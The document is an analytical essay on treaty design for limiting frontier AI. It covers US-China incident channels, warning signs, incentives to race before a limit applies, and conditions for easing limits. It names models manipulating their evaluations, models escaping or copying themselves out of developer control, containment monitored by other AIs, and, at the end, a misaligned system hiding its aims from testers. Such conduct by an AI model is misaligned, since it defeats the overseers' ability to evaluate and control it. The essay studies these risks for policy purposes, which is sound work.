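The International Atomic Energy Agency separates the technical judgment from the political one. Its inspectors report what they find, and a board of 35 governments decides by majority vote, with no vetoes, whether a country has failed to comply with its inspection agreement. If it has, the board reports the country to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

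UN sanctions on Iran came more than four years after its secret nuclear sites were exposed, and most of that delay came after inspectors had established the main facts. An Iranian exile group revealed the sites in August 2002. By November 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported that Iran had hidden an enrichment program for 18 years. The IAEA's board criticized Iran but put off a formal finding of non-compliance while three European governments negotiated with Tehran. It made that finding in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1, with Russia, China and ten others abstaining. The first UN sanctions followed in December 2006.

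The board had treated South Korea more leniently than Iran, even though South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had carried out undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments. The experiments were far smaller than Iran's program, and South Korea cooperated, so the board expressed serious concern but took no further action. That may have been sensible, but a country that expects the board to weigh friendships as well as evidence has less reason to accept its findings.

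Governments may also hesitate because they can't control what others do with a finding. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3, with China and Russia opposed. Israel attacked Iran the next day. It had prepared the attack long before the vote, but a diplomat voting on a future AI case would remember that one followed the other.

An AI agency built the same way could find against a small country, and consequences might follow. If it referred the United States or China to the Security Council, that country would veto any action. The treaty would therefore have to specify the consequence in advance and leave the agency to decide only whether the facts met the condition.

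### The US-China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other about some AI incidents, but they have not appointed anyone to judge them. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. It would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Trump and Xi had accepted the idea by the end of that week.

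Each government's published text has one sentence about the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as saying that the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". As with the dialogue, the Chinese sentence has "AI" instead of "SI", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Neither sentence mentions national security, so the channel could be broader than the American proposal, or the drafters may have left its scope to be decided later.

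Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Bessent's idea of warnings about a government's own models leaves it unclear who should call if criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank. Xi spoke in September of guarding against the misuse or malicious use of AI, which would cover the criminals but perhaps not a model that escaped from a test on its own. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. There might be little time to correct the mistake. Baptista and Chen (2026) write in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to judge the other's role.

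Cold War negotiators were more specific. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. A similar list for AI would be harder to write, but it could start with a few clear cases, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control or enters another country's military network.

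The channel does not seem to exist yet. Both texts promise to establish it, and on 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to set up, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, according to Xinhua, and the plan may include the channel. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or named the offices at each end.

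A working line also needs someone to answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit, the two governments promised to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They have not said how the military arrangements and the AI channel would fit together, although a serious AI incident could easily involve both.

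An alert on this channel would be a weak trigger because it would come from the state with the most reason to keep quiet, and nobody else would have to confirm it. The channel could still help if an alert started something small, such as a reply within an hour and a call between technical staff within a day. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, whom EconoTimes also quotes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even that.

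### Shared warning signs without trust

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) is the most direct attempt to design a trigger around this distrust. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She would limit an agreement between Washington and Beijing to the dangers of losing control of a system that can copy itself, speed up the development of its successors, evade oversight, or help cause a biological or cyber catastrophe, because neither side benefits from that. She does not expect them to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI.

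The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs that appear before such abilities do. Wagman suggests these:

- AI is rapidly taking over AI research.
- Models are making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations.
- Models are moving sharply toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities.
- A developer's use of compute is growing unusually fast.
- Developers are adopting practices that make it much harder for people to see what their systems are doing.

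If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reached it. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of development. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side complies out of self-interest.

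The treaty would need to specify how many signs are enough to start a pause. Suppose each of the five detects real danger 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, like the two teams above. If any one sign could start a pause, the chance of a false alarm would be 41 percent. Requiring three of the five would reduce that chance to below 1 percent and still detect 94 percent of real cases. Real signs would do worse because they are not independent. A company that automated its research would probably set off two or three at once.

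Rivals could estimate the growth in compute from power use and chip purchases, but most of the other evidence is inside companies. Wagman points out that embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes would solve this problem within a laboratory but not between governments. Someone would also have to judge whether the danger is growing faster than the safeguards, and the two governments could disagree about that even if they agreed on every sign. Wagman's design reduces the need to trust a rival's intentions, but both sides would still have to trust whoever assessed the evidence.

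Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose members, including the United States and China, inspect one another's controls on money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks then treat those countries with more caution. Countries often change their laws to get off the lists, so peer review can have consequences that states care about. Peer review works less well against powerful states. In 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the members suspended Russia but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's requests.

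### How the four triggers compare

The ratings below are for two rivals that have no inspectors inside each other's companies. Better access would improve the ratings for capability and verification the most.

| Trigger | Can rivals observe it? | Can they agree that it has happened? | How easily can one side dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Easily. Both use the same calendar | Easily, if the text names a day and an action | With difficulty. A government can only argue about whether the promised action took place, as with the November exchange |
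| Capability | With difficulty. The best evidence is inside the developer, though rivals can estimate compute from chips and power | With difficulty. In the example above, two honest teams split on almost a third of real crossings | Easily. A government can blame the tests, or say that the model only looks capable |
| Verification | Fairly easily. Both can attend a trial and count the violations that inspectors catch | Fairly easily, if they fix the pass mark beforehand | Fairly easily. Trials are few, and nobody can prove that there are no hidden sites |
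| Crisis | It varies. Large-scale damage is visible, but a company can hide a near miss | With difficulty. They may see the same damage and disagree about the cause | Easily. The developer holds most of the records, and a rival can call the event an ordinary attack or a staged one |

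## Racing to get in before a limit applies

Rivals can prepare for any trigger they can predict. If the next phase will hold companies and governments at the positions they have reached when it starts, each gains by getting further ahead before then. An agreement can therefore temporarily speed up the work its drafters wanted to slow.

The most obvious way to prepare for a limit is to exceed it before it applies, so that grandfathering exempts anything already finished. If training runs above a certain size become illegal in June, a company will try to complete its biggest run in May, and may then be able to use the model for as long as the ban lasts.

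Buyers can also stockpile. In 2023 the Netherlands announced that exporters would need licenses for more types of advanced chipmaking machines, which mainly affected sales to China. China's share of machine sales by ASML, the leading Dutch manufacturer, rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of that year to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders, but its Chinese customers had reason to take delivery before the limits applied.

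Staying just below a limit differs from racing to beat it because it continues after the limit takes effect. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips, to comply with the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The United States restricted the H800 too a year later, but DeepSeek kept the chips it had.

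### When rushing pays

A simple model shows when it makes sense to rush. Let V be the yearly value of the better position, T the expected length of the freeze in years, and C the cost of speeding up. Rushing pays if

V × T > C

Suppose a company learns that a freeze is coming. If it rushes, it can gain one extra month of progress for every three months of notice. Each extra month of progress is worth $4 billion a year while the freeze lasts. Rushing costs $10 billion upfront for chips and staff, plus $2 billion for each month of notice. These numbers are invented.

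With six months' notice, the company spends $22 billion to gain two months of progress, which is worth $8 billion for each year the freeze lasts. If the freeze lasts five years, the gain is worth $40 billion and rushing makes a profit of $18 billion. If it lasts two years, the gain is worth only $16 billion and rushing loses $6 billion. The table shows the profit or loss for other cases, in billions of dollars.

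| Notice | Cost of rushing | 2-year freeze | 5-year freeze | 10-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | −9 | −5 | +1 |
| 3 months | 16 | −8 | +4 | +24 |
| 6 months | 22 | −6 | +18 | +58 |
| 12 months | 34 | −2 | +46 | +126 |

A longer freeze makes the position more valuable without making it more expensive to reach. Longer notice gives the company more time to pull ahead and spreads the initial $10 billion over more progress. With more than 15 months' notice, rushing is worthwhile even if the freeze lasts only two years.

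Doubt about whether the freeze will happen weakens the incentive to rush. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the five-year freeze will never start, the expected length falls to two and a half years, and rushing on six months' notice loses $2 billion. The real loss would be smaller, because a company that had rushed would still be ahead of its competitors if there were no freeze.

The calculation also changes when a rival can rush. Suppose two companies each spend the $22 billion and each gain two months. Their relative positions stay the same, so if the value comes entirely from being ahead of the other, they have wasted $44 billion between them. But a company that held back while its rival rushed would fall two months behind, at a cost of $40 billion. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint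 on frontier AI is the rational choice for both states. In this example, restraint would save both companies money, but neither could safely choose it without knowing what the other was doing. If both rush, AI will also be two months closer to whatever the drafters feared when the limit takes effect.

News of a coming freeze might not speed companies up much if they are already racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between laboratories, estimates that three racing companies would get through the most rapid period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. But the model also treats the share of resources that each company puts into research as a choice, and the White House Accord does not restrict that choice. A company that expected a five-year freeze could move chips from serving customers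 to training models for six months.

This calculation no longer holds if a state could win the race outright by rushing. MIRI warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before others stop it. Other states with chips might then drop the agreement and join the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing country and finds that a mutual pause becomes more stable as the winner's advantage shrinks. The pause becomes less stable as confidence that superintelligence is possible grows, because the leader expects to win and the trailing country becomes desperate. A capability trigger set close to superintelligence would therefore take effect when countries were most tempted to ignore it.

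### The nuclear cut-off date

The NPT recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Governments began signing the treaty in July 1968, 18 months after the cut-off, so no country could qualify by testing quickly. China was the last to qualify, having exploded its first device in October 1964.

The cutoff date prevented a race for legal status, but it could not stop countries from building weapons outside the treaty. Historians think Israel assembled its first crude devices in May 1967, five months too late to qualify. India, which already had a plant for extracting plutonium, refused to join a treaty it called discriminatory and tested a device in 1974. Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined, and the treaty gave them no way to do so as nuclear powers.

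The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let existing nuclear powers keep their status without limiting their arsenals. The Soviet Union had fewer than 10,000 nuclear warheads in 1967 and about 40,000 in 1986. An AI agreement that used a past date to divide developers into licensed and unlicensed could have the same result if it put no limit on the licensed ones.

The case is weak evidence of how far countries would have gone to beat a future deadline, because few of them could have built a bomb in 18 months. A leading AI company, however, can train a new model in that time.

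### The rush before the test limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a better check on the model because both sides could test whenever they liked and knew exactly when the limit would begin. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 3 July 1974, but its 150-kiloton limit applied only from 31 March 1976. In the interval, they negotiated separate rules for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those the Soviet Union carried out for mining and construction.

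The American government's list of its tests shows roughly a dozen with yields above 200 kilotons in those 21 months. About half took place in the first three months of 1976, the last two weeks before the deadline. The list appears to show only one in the 21 months before the signing. Some of the tests may have been planned anyway, but weapons designers about to lose the ability to test at full power had good reason to hold them earlier.

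The Soviet record is less clear. Soviet scientists exploded several very large devices on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 1974 and 1975, but their biggest underground tests were in 1973, before the treaty. They may have been rushing too, or continuing an existing program.

Both governments said they would respect the limit even before ratification, so the rush only delayed compliance. It was also fairly harmless, since one more large underground test in Nevada did not make the next one easier. A similar rush in AI could do more harm, because a company can use a stronger model to help build the next one.

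Rushing to finish a project before a limit applies can lead to exemptions for other countries too, as happened with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan put its new battleship *Mutsu* into service less than three weeks before the conference opened. American and British negotiators thought the ship was incomplete and wanted Japan to scrap it. Japan, where schoolchildren had helped pay for the ship, refused. The settlement let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, but it also let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones.

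### What AI proposals would let people keep

Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. Their proposed ban on training does the same, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded its limit by mid-2025. But they would let people keep using those models, partly because developers have released the weights of many of them and nobody could recall every copy.

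To stop owners from improving the old models much, the treaty would cap further training of them at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. This would make a grandfathered model less valuable, but not worthless. If Claude Mythos took about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, it used a thousand times as much compute as the treaty would allow for a new model. A company that finished such a run the day before the treaty took effect could own one of the world's best models for as long as the halt lasted, which might be decades, a very large T in the model above.

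Exempting existing models is safe only if those models are themselves safe. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone trains a system that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. A successful rush to train such a system could therefore force governments to tighten the treaty before it takes effect.

Chips present a similar problem. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to register every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. The treaty would forbid splitting up clusters to stay under the limit. It would also count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not report chips as broken and repair them later.

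An appendix describes a plan to find the largest clusters on day 1, those above 1,000 chips by day 10, and those above 100 chips by day 100. Finding the smallest might take two years. Scher and colleagues concede that working in stages gives states more opportunities to hide chips. By their estimate, which assumes faster arithmetic than the earlier examples, 90 H100s would reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 130 days. An illegal run could therefore finish long before inspectors found the chips.

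Plan A creates a different incentive, because data centers built before the deal would survive its collapse. A government that doubted the deal would last could build as much as possible before signing, to be in a stronger position if it collapsed. The obvious fix is to count from an earlier date.

Plan A deals with leads more effectively because its pause sets a ceiling that others are allowed to reach. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier.

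In the model, a lead is worth something only until a rival catches up. Suppose the pause lasts five years but the rival catches up after one. The company with six months' notice would then spend $22 billion for an advantage worth only $8 billion, so it would do better to save its money.

The catch-up provision does not remove the incentive to cheat later, because a covert project could overtake the open ones during a pause. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, but this is reassuring only while the open ones are advancing. Equal positions may also be less stable than they sound. In Gan's model, an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, each country would constantly have to worry about the other cheating.

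### Would China accept second place?

In the *Lawfare* article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that binds both countries.

Public comment in China fits his premise. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Such comments do not show what Xi would accept in a private negotiation, but a freeze at current positions would confirm the experts' suspicion.

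History suggests that a trailing power can accept second place for a while if it gets something in return. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An AI agreement that lasted 12 years would be a considerable success, but it would need a way to revise the ratio before the trailing country lost patience.

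A threat to throttle makes refusing a deal worse for China but doesn't make second place more attractive. It also gives China notice, and if Chinese companies expected tighter chip controls whenever talks failed, they would buy all the chips and machines they could beforehand, as ASML's customers may have done in 2023. The threat would probably work best alongside terms that let China catch up, because Beijing would then also have something to gain from a deal.

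Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, observes that Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. He thinks Americans are most likely to reject the deal over these concessions, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Anthropic gives an example of the American objection in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, where it urges democracies to keep their advantage and not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

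Friedman's objection is serious, though the two positions may move closer together. Finke notes that states' incentives when they enter an agreement may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the next country. If the American lead shrinks from seven months to two, the United States gives up less by accepting a deal that lets China catch up, and if the lead is about to disappear anyway, protecting it is a poor reason to refuse a deal.

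### Short notice and past dates

The simplest remedy is to give less notice. In the example, a company facing a five-year freeze makes $18 billion by rushing if it has six months' warning but loses $5 billion if it has one month. In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

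Short notice works better for adjusting a limit than for introducing one. Governments cannot negotiate a treaty and pass the laws to enforce it without companies finding out, so companies will have notice as soon as people begin to expect a deal. Inspectors also need time to prepare, and Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years. If a limit took effect without warning, a company halfway through an expensive training run would lose its investment, so it would lobby hard against any agreement that allowed this.

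A retroactive baseline removes the reward for rushing by setting the cut-off in the past, as the NPT did. For example, governments that signed an agreement in late 2027 could exempt only models that existed on 1 January 2027. Developers could easily prove that a model qualified if they had deposited a digital fingerprint of its weights with both governments by that date. The fingerprint would show that the model had not changed since, without revealing the weights.

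Governments would have to ask for fingerprints before knowing whether they would need them, and some developers would take the request as a warning to hurry. The agreement would also make companies shut down newer models that customers already depended on. Courts might order compensation, and already published weights would stay in circulation. Chips are harder to date than models, and a baseline drawn from official records would miss the 100,000 to one million H100s that Scher and colleagues estimate smugglers had already brought into China.

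The largest drawback of using a past date is political, because it fixes the order of countries on that date. A trailing country can't try to overtake its rival, as it might have under a future deadline, so it must either accept its place or stay out, as India did.

### Freezing chips at signature

Governments could limit inputs such as new chips from the day they sign, while they are still preparing the rest of the agreement. A company without new chips can rush only as fast as its existing ones allow. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement not to start building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. That left about five weeks to start more silos, and the digging would be visible by satellite.

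Large data centers are about as visible as missile silos, so a ban on starting new ones could begin just as quickly. Such a limit can also fail. The 1972 agreement capped launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on fitting more warheads to each missile. AI companies would likewise shift effort to improving algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

Every month between signature and the full agreement would leave power lines, buildings and construction crews idle. If the agreement were then not ratified, governments would have paid those costs for nothing. A freeze on chips would also hurt China more if it still had far fewer of them, so Beijing might ask for a separate allowance to build up to an agreed level.

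### Keeping the line secret

Drafters could also make the start date or the threshold hard to predict. Suppose the two governments hold a draw on the first of each month, with a one-in-six chance that the freeze begins immediately. The average wait would be six months, but a training run that spans three draws would have a 58 percent chance of finishing before the freeze, and one that spans six would have a 33 percent chance.

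The lottery mainly deters big projects that are useless until complete. Companies could respond by doing shorter runs and saving usable versions along the way. Governments would also need inspectors ready by the first draw, since the freeze might begin then. A president whose country lost its lead because of a lottery would have trouble defending that at home.

A secret threshold is meant to keep companies from training models just below the limit. If only inspectors knew the exact limit, and developers knew only that it lay between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a careful company would stop at the lower number. A bolder one might go higher and, if it exceeded the limit, could object that it had broken a rule it was not allowed to read. A government whose officials learned the number could also let its own companies train right up to it while its rival's stayed well below. Secret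 test questions are more practical than a secret limit, because the parties can publish the rule and hide only the means of checking it.

### Paying the trailing side

Compensation gives a trailing country or company a reason not to rush. MIRI suggests offering members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses and giving poorer countries technical help. Scher and colleagues would let governments buy chips from their owners or subsidize electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. Buying all 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted would cost more than $600 billion at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100. Letting owners keep their chips and use them under supervision would cost far less.

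Payment can also encourage what it is supposed to discourage. Schneider and Kollmuss found in 2015 that chemical plants in Russia produced more waste greenhouse gases once they could earn carbon credits for destroying those gases. If a government paid companies per chip, they would have a reason to buy more chips before the program began. A country might hide its best models if it received more help the further behind it was.

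A fixed benefit avoids most of this racing. The United States could promise China a set number of computing hours each year, or access to particular models, regardless of what China owned when the limit began. But the same hours could help Chinese engineers catch up faster than the United States intended, so American officials would want to supervise how China used them. China would then depend on American data centers for part of its AI, and would want a guarantee that the United States could not switch them off in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

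## Conditions for easing or ending limits

A country may accept limits for ten years that it would refuse if they were permanent. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a permanent nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Italy, West Germany and other countries without nuclear weapons objected to renouncing them forever, so the final text left the decision on whether to make the treaty permanent to a later conference, held in 1995. Governments would probably object more strongly to permanent limits on AI, because most want the medicines and economic growth that advanced AI might bring.

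If an agreement includes no way to end its limits, they will probably end anyway, when one government loses patience or suspects another of cheating. The others would then have to respond in a hurry. An agreed way to end the limits would let governments ease them together, for a reason related to safety.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke has studied this problem in the most detail. The paper assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the compute used for training, while a few weaker countries stay outside the agreement. No signatory can switch off another's data centers, so a country that cheats mainly risks its reputation. The parties would raise the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would no longer limit training.

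Leaving a compute cap unchanged eases the limit over time if algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, then a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in five years will match one of about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. To hold capabilities constant, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies criteria for ending the agreement entirely. They mostly specify how long they last and how a member can leave.

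| Agreement | Planned length | Notice for leaving | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made permanent | 3 months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
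| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| START nuclear arms treaty, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, 2019 and 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text says three.)

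These treaties are a poor guide to ending limits on AI, because most of them restrict things that their supporters never wanted back. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Finke does not cover, is a closer comparison. UN restrictions on Iran's missile program would end after eight years, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. The agency never reached that conclusion, so the restrictions lapsed at the eight-year deadline in October 2023, when Iran was enriching uranium to close to weapons grade. The deadline prevented the restrictions from continuing indefinitely without a conclusion from the agency, but it also lifted them when the danger had grown.

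### Leaving early

Most of the treaties in the table let a member leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. When President Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Russia objected but could not block the withdrawal.

Finke recommends a similar clause for AI, with four months' notice. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement has just bought enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data center for them. The signatories need to be free of the cap before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12 months. A notice period longer than four months could leave the signatories still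 bound when the outsider started training. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

The figure depends on construction times staying about the same and signatories being unable to foresee or prevent an outsider's build-up. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

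The MIRI treaty's 12-month notice period gives the remaining members time to respond, because Scher and colleagues worry more about what the departing country will do. Under Finke's rule, the others could respond by leaving too. If China gave notice on 1 March and the United States a week later, both would be free of the agreement in early July. A withdrawal by either country would therefore probably end the agreement.

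Drafters also need to prevent a member from using up its notice period in advance. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that it needed only one more day. Many governments still do not recognize the withdrawal. An AI treaty could state that the full notice period starts again if a member suspends its withdrawal and later revives it.

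A minimum term is another safeguard. No country could leave the Washington Naval Treaty before the end of 1936, however alarmed it was. A country that feared being trapped might not sign such a binding agreement, but a minimum of two or three years would at least stop a government from joining, learning what its rivals had and leaving at once.

### Finke's four tests

Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four tests:

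1. Accuracy: the condition holds only when AI development has really become safer, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind still has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
4. Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

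The list is in Finke's order of importance, which depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large benefits from it. Such governments would most want to avoid lifting the limits too early or keeping them too long. Finke thinks verifiability, sovereignty and precedent matter more to less fearful governments, which for now include Washington and probably Beijing.

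The ratings are Finke's own judgments.

| Condition for easing limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
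| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

An agreement that doesn't say when its limits should ease can still end. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. One party can sometimes leave if circumstances change fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw, such as an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building better AI than the signatories have. But requiring unanimous consent would give every member a veto over resuming development, so the limits could continue long after the danger had passed.

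A record without AI accidents is an attractive condition because people already count such accidents. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 to malicious actors. However, good behavior by models kept under a cap may not show that more capable models would behave well, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could deliberately cause an incident. The high rating for verifiability also looks generous. Finke acknowledges that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and two rivals would have good reason to dispute this.

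A single global AI project would reduce the pressure to race, since the main competitors would be working together. But it would require cooperation that may be unprecedented. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the limits in force by refusing.

Preparedness includes research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy. One simple way to combine the ratings is to give 2 points for high, 1 for medium and 0 for low, then weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Preparedness then comes first with 13 points, and an absence of incidents second with 11. If verifiability moves to the top of the order, the absence of incidents comes first, by 13 to 12. The points are arbitrary, but they show how two less frightened governments could choose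 a condition that is a much weaker indicator of whether AI is safe.

Finke does not choose a measure of preparedness, because researchers have not agreed on one. The final recommendation is to start the limits now and settle the conditions later:

- The agreement lasts five years, during which the members set up an organization to propose relaxation conditions and later judge whether they have been met.
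- The conditions must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
- The members must accept the conditions themselves. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A member can leave because of extraordinary events with four months' notice.

Ozone diplomats also signed a framework convention first and agreed on the details two years later. They had no limits in the meantime, but Finke would begin with the compute cap because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The first five years would also show how the limits affect safety research.

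The plan lets a government join without accepting another country's idea of "safe". It also means members sign before they know whether they can ever agree on what "safe" means. Finke suggests that approval from only some members could be enough, but the United States and China would surely both want to be among them.

### Conditions in other proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. More than 71,000 people have signed it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

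Failure to meet either condition could keep the ban in place, but the statement does not name anyone to judge whether they are met. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organizers' polling found 64 percent agreement with their position and 5 percent support for the status quo. It is unclear whether 64 percent support for *lifting* the ban would count as strong, or which country's public would have to give it. A vote in Congress might settle the matter in the United States. The Chinese government has so much influence over what people can say that American officials would have little reason to trust a poll there, whatever its result.

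Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions, including a record of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger but still be too short. They prefer an agreement that allows a long halt, which leaders can shorten if they later decide that less time is enough.

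Even if alignment methods built up a good record during the halt, researchers could have tested them only on models weak enough to be legal. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear in more capable models. To end the halt, someone would eventually have to decide that success on the weaker models was good enough evidence.

Plan A tries to close this gap by easing the limits in steps. It begins with a temporary pause on all new training while governments negotiate, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. In the early 2030s, the United States and China let companies train more capable models up to a common ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the requirements get stricter as the AI gets more capable.

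For AIs up to the level of top human experts, the main requirement is containment. These systems may not be fully aligned, so they run in guarded data centers whose network links are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence requires stronger evidence, namely an alignment method that will provably work on it. The scenario also puts this in 2040, but Alexander says the date is only for the sake of the story and that he would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

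By then, people would be relying on AI systems to tell them whether to build more powerful ones. That is reasonable only if the earlier judgment about alignment was right, and that judgment would be hard to check. Kokotajlo warns in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a misaligned system clever enough to understand its situation might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Testers would see the same good behavior from that system as from an honest one.

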